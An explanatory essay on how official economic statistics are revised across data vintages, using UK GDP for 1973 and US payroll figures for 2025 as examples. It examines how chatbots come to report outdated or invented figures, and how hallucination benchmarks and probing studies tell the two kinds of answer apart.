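# Outdated figures, data revisions and how AI models should date what they report

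## How official figures are revised and how models come to hold old ones

Economic statistics such as gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) and payroll employment (the number of people on employers' payrolls) are estimates. The agencies that compile them publish an early value within weeks and revise it as fuller information comes in, often several times and sometimes decades later. The old values remain in press releases, news stories and copies of databases. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from that text and search through it. They may therefore give a figure that an agency published and later changed. They may also give one that no agency ever published. "Hallucination" usually means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and people disagree about whether an outdated official figure counts as one.

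A small British test produced both sorts of answer to the same question. In the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), the data scientists Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked eleven chatbots and search tools, two of them running offline, for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They ran the test on 4 and 5 June 2025 and chose an old year because they expected only a few specialist sites to have the figures. They treated the current Office for National Statistics (ONS) values as correct.

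| Answer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current series | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Google Search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 (also 3.4) | 3.7 (also 13.2) |
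| Llama 3.1 offline, run 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 offline, run 2 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 offline, run 3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 offline, run 4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.8 |

ChatGPT's near miss came from official figures, two of which the ONS had since revised. Its reference led to an ONS page whose data stop in 2018 and whose address differs from the current one only in its last few letters. DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product*, an aggregator's copy of the old series, has 5, 0.1, −0.9 and −0.4 for the four quarters of 1973, the same figures ChatGPT gave. FRED's *National Accounts*, a copy of the UK series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updated in February 2026, has 4.908 for the first quarter. Since 4.95 rounds to 5.0, the revision that put ChatGPT's first-quarter figure out of date may have been as small as 0.04 of a percentage point.

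Nellis and Furness suspected that Copilot's first answer came from another superseded page, but they did not find the page. All four values are 0.2 to 0.4 points above the current ones. They could come from an older or differently defined series, or from a misreading of the right one. Copilot answered the same prompt correctly on the second try.

Llama 3.1, a Meta model that the testers ran on their own computer without web access, gave different numbers in each of four runs, even though all four were in one session and the earlier answers were part of the input for the later ones. In three of the runs, it reported that the economy shrank in the first quarter of 1973, which in the old ONS series has the fastest growth of any quarter between 1955 and early 2018.

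### Periods, releases and vintages

Economists have a small vocabulary for keeping such answers apart. The *reference period* is the month, quarter or year that a figure describes, here a quarter of 1973. A *release* is one dated publication of figures by an agency. A *vintage* is the state of a data series as it stood on a given date. Write y(t, v) for the value of period t in vintage v. ChatGPT's figure for the first quarter and the ONS's current one are then

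y(1973 Q1, 2018) = 5.0
y(1973 Q1, 2025) = 4.9

and the *revision* from an earlier vintage v₁ to a later vintage v₂ is y(t, v₂) − y(t, v₁), in this case −0.1. The *first print* is the value in the first release that covers the period. The *latest figure* is the value in the newest vintage, which the agency may itself revise. *Real-time data* are the data as people had them on some past date, without later revisions.

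A question such as "how fast did the UK grow in early 1973?" specifies the period t but not the vintage v. The person asking usually wants the newest vintage, but not always. Samuel Williamson, of the historical data site MeasuringWorth, looked up UK growth between 1958 and 1959 in 51 annual government reports and found 18 different values, from 2.66 to 4.68 percent. He argues that the relevant number for a historian who wants to know how people reacted at the time is the 2.66 percent in the 1960 report. Someone who wants the most consistent series might prefer the 4.68 percent in the 2012 report, but the 2011 report gave 4.28 percent, and Williamson saw little reason to expect the 2013 report to keep the 2012 figure.

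### One payroll figure and its four values

US payroll employment shows the revision routine better than British GDP does because its revisions follow a fixed calendar. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a random sample of employers how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), reports that arrive by the last Friday of the month go into a first preliminary estimate, which BLS normally publishes on the first Friday of the next month. Later reports go into a second estimate one month later and a third the month after that. According to BLS slides, the average share of responses received from 2020 to 2023 was 68.3 percent for the first estimate, 89.0 percent for the second and 92.8 percent for the third. BLS also recalculates its seasonal factors, which remove regular swings such as Christmas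 hiring, for each estimate.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could avoid these revisions by waiting longer to publish, but it explains that users badly want the earliest possible figures and that the first estimate is generally very good.

The table below shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics' published estimates of the monthly change in jobs, in thousands, for four months of 2025. The first three values for each month come from the bureau's revision tables, and the last column comes from *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 11 February 2026.

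| Reference month | Apr 2025 vintage | May 2025 | Jun 2025 | Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 228 | 185 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 67 |
| April | | 177 | 147 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 108 |
| May | | | 139 | 144 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| June | | | | 147 | 14 | −13 | −20 |

Each column is a vintage, meaning the figures a reader had that month. Each row is the history of one reference period, with the first print on the left. The official job gain for March 2025 was reported as 228,000 in April, 185,000 in May and 120,000 in June. BLS calls that third value the final sample-based estimate and then holds it constant. But "final" refers only to the survey, and in February 2026 the figure changed again, to 67,000.

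That last step is the annual *benchmark revision*, which replaces the survey's estimate for March with a much fuller count. The count comes mainly from the employment reports that nearly all US employers must file with state unemployment insurance agencies four times a year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), these reports cover about 97 percent of the jobs within the survey's scope, and BLS works out the other 3 percent from sources such as railroad pension records.

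BLS also adjusts the months between the two benchmarks, because otherwise the series would jump. It assumes that the survey's error built up at a steady rate since the previous March. If the new count differs from the survey's estimate by D, the employment level k months after the old benchmark moves by (k/12) × D, and each monthly change moves by D/12. For March 2025, D was −862,000 before seasonal adjustment, or about −72,000 a month. The seasonally adjusted gain for March fell by only 53,000, presumably because BLS re-estimated the seasonal factors at the same time. For the nine months after the benchmark, BLS adds the survey's monthly changes to the corrected March level and updates its forecast of the jobs that new businesses create and closing ones destroy. June 2025 is one of those nine months, so its monthly change was revised only from −13,000 to −20,000.

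The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces a preliminary estimate of its benchmark revision months before applying it. Its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* estimated a revision of −911,000 to the level of employment for March 2025, but BLS did not change the official series until February 2026. For several months, the latest official figure was one that the agency expected to cut. The 2026 edition of the report, published on 28 August 2026, estimates a revision of −79,000 for March 2026 and leaves the official estimates unchanged until February 2027. A person or a model can therefore quote the current table accurately and still omit a revision that BLS has already announced.

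The figure for March 2025 is not final either. With each benchmark, BLS redoes the seasonal adjustment for five years of data, and the February 2026 release did so back to January 2021. If that window keeps moving forward a year at a time, the March 2025 figure could still change slightly until February 2030.

The latest vintage of a figure is the agency's current best estimate, and it can still be wrong. BLS describes the benchmark revision as the difference between two independent counts, each with its own sources of error. In *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) writes that the main problem in the previous year's revision was that firms had given different headcounts to the survey and to the insurance system, and that he doesn't know which were right. It is reasonable to prefer the insurance count because it is far more complete. But an answer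 that differs from the latest official figure isn't always wrong about the real number of jobs.

### Three ways a figure goes out of date

People use "outdated" for at least three situations, and they need separating because the evidence that exposes each one is different.

The simplest way for a figure to become outdated is for data on a newer period to come out. On 11 February 2026, BLS reported that US unemployment was 4.3 percent in January, against 4.4 percent in December. Anyone who gave 4.4 percent as the current rate was right until that morning and wrong afterwards, although BLS had not changed the December figure. A reader who sees "4.4 percent in December 2025" can tell from the period label alone that figures for later months may exist.

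Re-estimation keeps t fixed and changes v, as when the March 2025 gain was revised from 228,000 to 67,000. This is harder to notice because the label "March 2025" is accurate for both numbers, and a reader who has only one of them gets no hint that the other exists. ChatGPT's 5.0 was out of date in this way. The old ONS page was also outdated, but it still gave correct answers to half the question because its values for the third and fourth quarters of 1973 agreed with the current ones.

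Third, the agency may change what it measures or the prices it uses, so that y itself is different. On 25 October 1973 a minister told Parliament that domestic output had risen 2½ percent in the first quarter of that year, according to Hansard (1973), the official record of its debates. The figure today is 4.9 percent. The minister was quoting an estimate based on output alone, and he said that the three separate measures of domestic product were diverging. Growth rates in Hansard (1973) from that June use 1963 prices and "factor cost", which excludes taxes on spending. A modern series uses other prices and includes those taxes. Only some of the 2.4-point gap is therefore a revision based on better data. Some comes from changes in definition and prices, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using these figures alone.

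Re-estimation and redefinition often arrive in the same release. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) lists late source data, new seasonal factors, new methods and new international standards among its reasons for revising GDP. Williamson and Berkes, in *Fifty years of revisions in the official estimates of GDP*, give a similar mix for the UK's postwar record: updated price levels, new data, changes of technique, and the move to the European System of Accounts, a common set of rules that changed what counts as GDP. Nellis and Furness could not find out why the ONS had changed its 1973 numbers after 2018. The three categories describe causes, so a single revised number may fall into more than one.

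Some wrong answers look outdated but have another cause. The Google Search summary gave 9.6 percent for the first quarter of 1973, nearly double the right value. Compounding the quarterly rates in FRED's copy of the series gives growth over the same quarter *a year earlier* of 9.6, 7.0, 5.7 and 3.7 percent for the four quarters of 1973. The summary gave 9.6, 6.5, 5.8 and 3.7, taking the first of the two values it offered for each of the last two quarters. Two of these match exactly and a third is a tenth off. Most likely, the summary used annual growth rates to answer a question about quarterly ones. A note about the date of the data would not have caught that mistake.

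### Recall, retrieval and the knowledge cutoff

A model can get a figure in two ways. In *recall*, it answers from what it learned in training. In *retrieval*, the system around the model first fetches documents or database entries and passes them to the model with the question.

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, whenever the prediction is off. They don't enter facts one at a time. A number that appears next to the same words in thousands of articles becomes a likely continuation of those words, while one that appears in a single row of one table may leave hardly any trace. The model can still answer fluently, because it can always produce some next word. Chatbots normally choose among likely words partly at random, so a weakly learned number can come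 out differently on each run, which explains Llama's four answers.

DeepSeek's offline model, which also took part in the 1973 test, printed its intermediate reasoning, which shows how such numbers come about. The reasoning starts from a guess that the UK grew 5 or 6 percent that year, tries several ways of spreading that growth over four quarters, and ends with 4, 3, 5 and −2, without using any stored quarterly figure. Unlike Llama's numbers, these were labelled "hypothetical" and came with advice to consult the ONS.

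The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. It limits both the events and the data vintages a model has information about. A model can recall y(t, v) only for v up to the cutoff, whatever t is. For the March 2025 payroll gain, a model whose training text ended in late April 2025 could have learned only 228,000. A model with a December 2025 cutoff could have learned 228,000, 185,000 or 120,000. Neither could have learned the current official figure of 67,000, even though March 2025 is before both cutoffs.

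A later cutoff removes that barrier but doesn't determine which value the model gives. All four values would then be in the training text, but probably not in equal amounts, since a jobs report makes news on the day it comes out and a revision to an old month tends to get a sentence near the end. The Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Total nonfarm payroll employment rose 228,000 in March 2025* (2025) was still online under that title in February 2026, with a suggested citation. The page is a legitimate, dated record of what the agency reported in April 2025, but a model that learns the sentence in the title learns the month and the number without learning when the number was published.

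Retrieval gets around the cutoff by letting a system fetch a page written this morning, but it doesn't by itself distinguish pages that are still updated from pages that aren't. The Office for National Statistics' *Gross Domestic Product* page for a closely related growth series listed four versions of it in 2024. Three had release dates from March or May of that year, and the fourth, from a dataset the ONS had stopped updating, was dated 27 April 2018. DBnomics' *GDP first quarterly estimate time series* shows the current dataset reaching the third quarter of 2026 by mid-November. For 1973, however, the current and discontinued datasets both have a full set of plausible numbers under nearly the same name. A search that finds the discontinued one gives an outdated answer from an official source, as ChatGPT's did.

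So knowing whether a model searched the web or relied on memory isn't enough to identify what went wrong. ChatGPT retrieved an outdated figure, and a model answering from memory could also give an outdated figure for March 2025. Perplexity, which searches the web, returned different numbers on every run of the 1973 question, much as offline Llama did. To find out what went wrong with a particular answer, someone has to compare it with the vintages that existed. Nellis and Furness could do this for ChatGPT because it had cited its page, but they had only a suspicion about Copilot. American payroll figures are easier to check. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* uses archives of each payroll release, available through the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis, so a researcher can look up whether a model's number was ever the official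 one, and when.

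## The view that an outdated answer is a wrong answer

On one view, a model's outdated number should be graded as wrong even if archives show that it was once official. People usually ask a question because they are about to act on the answer, so the answer has to be true when they ask. An answer that stopped being true last year therefore fails them as much as one the model made up.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses a case from German tenancy law that supports this view. Until the end of 2024, a tenant who objected to a notice of termination had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email is enough. If a landlord gets such an email in February 2025, asks a chatbot whether it counts, and is given the old rule, he will reject a valid objection. It won't help him that the rule was correct a couple of months earlier. The old rule may even do more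 damage than an invented one, because he will find plenty of older pages that agree with it if he checks online, whereas a quick search would probably show that an invented rule was false.

### Outdatedness as a type of hallucination

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, count outdated answers as one of six types of factual hallucination. This type, "outdatedness hallucination", covers content that was correct at some point in the past but is now out of date. In their example, a model trained on text from before 2021 names Donald Trump as the present US president, when the right answer was Joe Biden. On this view, the same answer became correct again when Trump returned to office in January 2025, even though the model had not changed, because only the match with the present counts.

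Their other example fits the definition badly. Asked who won the 2022 World Cup, the model describes France's 4–2 win in the 2018 final, but it was never true that France won in 2022. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has the same problem with a type called "temporal disorientation", which includes outdated facts. Its example is a claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but he has never won it. The difference between an outdated answer and one that was never true doesn't matter to anyone who grades only against the present answer, since both are wrong.

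Later surveys repeat the category, though not always independently. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adopted the type and its definition in a later revision, but it shares several authors with the paper it draws on. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues list contradiction of known facts and fabrication as the types of hallucination, and outdated knowledge as one of the causes. They note that a model asked about events beyond its training data may either fabricate an answer or give one that used to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also treats outdated knowledge as a cause. The landlord's chatbot's answer is a hallucination under all of these surveys, although they disagree about whether outdatedness is a type of hallucination or a cause of it.

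### Tests that grade against the present

A test built on this view needs an answer key that is updated as facts change. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, FreshQA, in *FreshLLMs*. They divided its 600 questions into never-changing, slow-changing, fast-changing and false-premise questions. They gave each question a date for its next review and left out any whose answer was likely to change more than once a week. Human graders marked every response twice, once for the main answer and once, more strictly, for every claim in it. In April 2023 the models scored between 0.8 and 32 percent under strict grading. On fast-changing questions GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, never scored above 15 percent.

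Two of FreshQA's rules show how this view affects grading. Under strict grading, a model that warns that its information may be outdated gets credit only if the fact has evidently not changed, which means the warning was unnecessary. An answer based on old information also gets full credit if it happens to match the current one. Vu and colleagues point out that a model trained in 2021 could correctly name *Succession* as the latest Emmy winner for drama in 2023, because the series had also won in 2020.

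*RealTime QA* (2022) replaced the questions instead of the answers. It released about 30 new ones every Saturday and closed submissions a week later. People could still test a system on an old week's questions if it used only data available that week. Both designs require labour. *OKBench* (2025) describes FreshQA as dependent on regular human work and RealTime QA as tied to the news quizzes that supply its questions. The plan for *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for AI search systems, is to update it only once a year because of the cost.

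Newer tests update the answer key automatically. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses a program to fetch the right answer at the moment the model gives its own. Part of the models' difficulty was confusion about today's date. Accuracy rose from 16.0 to 30.6 percent as the testers added instructions to anchor the question in time and to distinguish the current date from dates on retrieved pages.

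### Medical guidelines and amended statutes

The view is appealing in medicine, because a patient needs the treatment recommended today. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents TempoMed-Bench, a test built from 721 points on which a newer version of a clinical guideline differs from an older one. Each point has a multiple-choice question that offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations from neither version, and "I don't know". The table shows how three of the tested models answered, in percent.

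| Model | Current | Outdated | In neither version | Don't know | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 picked the outdated recommendation about five times as often as the other two wrong ones combined. These models are no longer the newest, and multiple-choice questions may overstate their accuracy. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work in which models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words. *ViAdminShift* also stores the old answer beside the new one, so it can count outdated answers separately from other errors. The view that an outdated answer is wrong doesn't require a separate count, but keeping one takes little extra work.

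Guan and colleagues then asked what an older guideline had recommended, naming its year. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its level on current guidelines. Search tools helped unevenly. With one set of tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7 to 51.9 percent on the older guidelines and from 79.7 to 85.3 percent on the current ones. With another set, it rose six points on the older guidelines and fell three on the current ones.

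The German statute study deliberately includes questions that require the newer version of a law and questions that require the older one. An AI model drafted 697 questions from successive versions of six federal laws, and two senior law students and a lawyer kept 312. Of these, 115 depend on an amendment made after the tested models' knowledge cutoff. The other 197 describe events from before an amendment, so the older version governs them. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful from 24 August of that year.

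Prior and colleagues compared models answering from memory, models with web search, and models given only the statute versions in force on the date in the question. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample. The figures below are the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome. Where the two methods of date-filtered retrieval produced different figures, both are shown. The last three rows cover the 113 older-law questions that depend on a single provision.

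| Model | Version needed | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | amended | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | amended | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 / 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | older | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 35.4 | 63.7 | 81.4 / 78.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | older | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 / 50.4 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40 percent from memory is worse than it looks, because many of the questions amount to yes or no, and guessing would get about half of those right. None of its answers had fully correct reasoning, and it never declined to answer. With web search, scores on the older-law questions were 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events happened before late October 2014.

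In the blood-sample question, it is true today that the officer's order was unlawful, but the reason is in the old statute, so "true when they ask" can't simply mean "in the newest document". Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test around this in *Time Present and Time Past*, with 3,050 questions on Bangladeshi customs rules in which every version of a rule stays correct for its own period. On questions with a single date, an answer with the wrong date scores zero, even if the rest is right. The best model averaged 68.5 percent. When the prompt contained a version that didn't apply, the best score was 26.7 percent.

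The view works well for law, provided that the grader works out which date the question is about. An amendment takes effect on a particular day, so the date of the events determines which version is right.

### Where revised statistics don't fit

A revised statistic has no day on which the correct answer changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published both 228,000 and 67,000 as figures for US job growth in March 2025, and the month alone doesn't determine which one to report.

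Li and colleagues' definition also fits this case poorly, because it requires an outdated answer to have once been correct. Trump really was president before Biden, but if 67,000 is close to the truth, the economy never added 228,000 jobs that month. Read strictly, the definition makes the larger figure an ordinary error rather than an outdated one. The figure counts as outdated only if "correct" means "official", and then the view no longer rests on what is true. A defender can fairly answer that the user wants the best available estimate. That is a good reason to prefer 67,000, but it is a different standard from the one that worked for the landlord.

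A grader also needs one correct value to mark against, and in these series that value keeps changing. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports that an average US payroll observation is revised 12.9 times and a GDP observation 10.3 times, though some of these revisions are just changes of price base. Only 0.9 percent of the GDP observations were never revised.

Fixed answer keys go out of date even on easier material. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five widely used factual tests, picked out the questions whose answers change over time, and compared each stored answer with what they could find online in July 2025. Between 24 and 64 percent of the stored answers no longer matched. One key still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly said India lost the point. GPT-4o-mini gave answers that matched the current fact but not the key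 on 17 to 24 percent of these questions, depending on the test. The online lookup was right only about 90 percent of the time, so the figures are approximate, but that error rate is too small to account for the result.

An outdated answer key matters more when it decides what counts as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs its AI judge to label any claim that the reference answer explicitly contradicts as a hallucination. A key from autumn 2025 would have 120,000 for March, so a model that gave today's official figure of 67,000 would be marked as hallucinating. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confidently incorrect response, which has the same problem unless someone specifies which vintage of the data to check the response against.

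Regular review of answer keys would help, but the usual way of scheduling it overlooks revisions. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) object that most tests split answers into current and outdated regardless of how fast they change. They label 4,031 questions on a twelve-step scale from "within an hour" to "never". A question about British growth in early 1973 would probably be labelled "never", since the quarter ended half a century ago, yet the official answer has changed since 2018. *DeepFact* (2026) proposes continually auditing and correcting the answer key, which is closer to what is needed for revised data.

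### The latest value on the day of asking

The best reply to all this is to write the date into the standard. The right answer for period t on day d is the value in the newest vintage published by that day:

key(t, d) = y(t, v_d), where v_d is the newest vintage available on day d.

The answer key for job growth in March 2025 changes with each official revision, falling from 228,000 in April 2025 to 67,000 on 11 February 2026. Each day has one right value, which anyone with the archived releases can work out later.

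*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to financial data. Each question has a fixed wording and a program that queries a professional data service every day and saves a dated answer key. A model is always graded against the key for the day it answered. Six recent models with web search got between 70.9 and 76.7 percent right. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed at least once, and copying the previous day's key failed on more than 60 percent of the questions. For four questions, the first day's answer was wrong on the second day and correct again on the third.

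That shows the method is practical, but it has hardly been tested on revisions yet. All 76 changes came on questions where data for a newer period had arrived, and no answer changed on the 16 questions where the period stayed the same. The test also rejects any question that contains a calendar date, so it can't include one about March 2025. The program would presumably pick up a revised value just as well, since it queries the database again.

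The standard also has to specify a publisher. Some of the models gave 1.247 percent, from a data aggregator, for a Chinese bond yield that the official source listed as 1.2439 percent. For growth rates, the standard must also specify which release supplies the earlier of the two levels being compared, because that choice affects the result. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) makes this point about GPT-5's estimates of current economic data, where only 12.1 percent of the model's 7,078 written rationales specified the data vintage.

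Even with those details settled, "latest published" sometimes rewards an answer that the publisher expects to change. The correct answer for March 2025 stayed 120,000 for months after the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced the coming benchmark cut. I would still accept the standard as a default for grading, because the alternatives are to guess at the next revision or to have no answer key.

Treating an outdated answer as wrong can mislead people who want an earlier vintage of the data. Suppose a reader is checking an April 2025 news story that reported 228,000 new jobs. The chatbot gives 67,000, the grader marks it correct, and the reader concludes that the newspaper was out by 161,000, when it had accurately reported the official figure at the time. Economists also need earlier vintages. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses archived ones because a fair test of a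 recession signal can use only the numbers that policymakers had at the time.

Such users can protect themselves by asking what the bureau *reported in April 2025*, a question that has one permanent answer. But someone who doesn't know that the figures get revised has no reason to word it that way, and will ask how many jobs the US added in March 2025, just as someone who wants the newest number would.

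## The view that outdated recall and invention are different faults

In the test on Britain's growth in 1973, ChatGPT took its outdated figure from an old Office for National Statistics (ONS) page, while Llama, running offline, gave a different number on every run.

On a second view of hallucination, the difference between an outdated answer and an invented one matters more than the fact that both are wrong. An outdated answer repeats something a source once reported, while an invented answer has no source. The two faults have different causes, so they need different repairs. ChatGPT would have been right if its search had found the newer ONS page. Llama had no source to update, so it needed either access to the data or the ability to decline the question.

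### Measuring against the training text

This view needs a definition of hallucination that doesn't depend on what is true today. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or its prompt. They treat factuality, meaning correctness according to some outside authority, separately. In their example, someone asks a model with a September 2023 cutoff about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo 2021. That answer became wrong when Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but they don't call it a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

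By the same definition, a true answer can be a hallucination. Suppose the prompt contains a document in which the 2024 Games took place in Cape Town, and the user asks where they were held according to the document. "Paris" is true but contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues call this an *intrinsic* hallucination. An *extrinsic* hallucination, such as praise for the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, is inconsistent with the training data.

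*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction and credits it to earlier work by Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues. But usage isn't settled. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) lists outdated knowledge among the causes of "factuality hallucinations", much as the survey by Huang and colleagues does.

Bang and colleagues separate the two faults for a practical reason. A model that declines to answer when it lacks support will invent less, but its knowledge will stay the same. Supplying newer text can correct outdated answers. A test that mixes the two faults can't show which of these repairs worked.

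The definition is permissive, though, because support from any part of the training data is enough. A model that repeated a newspaper's misprint from its training data would not count as hallucinating. The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. They test for invention by asking about things that don't exist.

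For economic statistics, archived vintages could serve as the stand-in. The April 2025 release put US job growth in March at 228,000, so a model that gives that figure probably learned it from the release or from news reports. A match with a British growth rate is weaker evidence of recall, because those rates have only one decimal place. A model guessing evenly between −2 and 4 percent has 61 values to choose from, so if the archives hold three different values for the quarter, about one guess in twenty will match by luck. Asking the question several times would help, since a lucky guess is unlikely to repeat.

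### Five kinds of answer about facts that change

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for the difference between outdated and invented answers inside the models. They used Wikidata, the free database linked to Wikipedia, to collect histories of who held a post and when. These histories cover 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations, and owners. Each of their 3,511 questions asks who held a post in a given year between 2010 and 2026, and they kept only years in which one holder served throughout.

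They put the questions to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (weights) and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They call a fact *drifted* for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in their April 2026 copy of Wikidata. They sorted the answers by whether the fact had drifted and which holder, if any, the answer matched. The examples below come from Llama-2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

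| Category | Fact changed since cutoff? | The answer matches | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder replaced before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (right answer: Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder replaced before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (Luis Enrique) |
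| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | No recorded holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (Jelavić) |

Llama-2's training text ended in September 2022, when Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania, so the model gave the newest answer it could have learned. That answer has since become outdated, but the answer about Tuchel was outdated even then, because he had already left Paris.

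"Confabulation" here means only that the answer matches no name in the recorded history. Elbadry and colleagues point out that this can also happen because Wikidata has a gap or because an alternative name isn't recognized. By their count, all six models gave more unmatched answers than outdated ones on facts that had changed. Llama-2 gave 864 unmatched answers and 355 outdated ones, and Gemma-2-9B gave 135 and 127.

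### Reading the difference from a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which the next layer takes as input. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads this list. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

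To train a linear probe, researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known labels and leave the language model unchanged. The probe can do little more than add, so if it works on new examples, the hidden state probably contains the information in a form that is easy to read. Elbadry and colleagues read the hidden state at the first meaningful piece of the answer. They trained each probe on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts.

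The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a changed fact, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90 percent of the probe's verdicts are right.

One probe separated stale-recall answers from confabulations. Another predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff.

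| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, outdated or invented | AUROC, fact changed | Stale-recall answers | Confabulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 0.965 | 0.914 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 0.990 | 0.925 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 0.987 | 0.923 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 0.889 | 0.827 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 0.939 | 0.801 | 71 | 135 |
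| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 0.995 | 0.828 | 41 | 187 |

The first column of results is the best evidence for this view, since it shows that a model's internal states differ between outdated and invented answers. However, the samples are small. Qwen gave only 18 stale-recall answers, and its result of 0.889 has a margin of error of 0.11 either way. The results also don't show whether the probe can separate invented answers from ones like "Wolf", which were current at the cutoff.

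A model can't contain news from after its cutoff, so the second probe must be using indirect signs. One is the year in the question, since questions about recent years mostly concern facts that have changed. With all years included, the probe scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so Elbadry and colleagues restricted the main test to years after each cutoff, which gave the figures in the table.

How often a post changes hands might also indicate that an answer is outdated. To test this, the researchers scored each fact by its rate of change before the cutoff, without looking inside the model. This score reached 0.71, against 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. For facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the history was useless, but the probe still reached 0.78.

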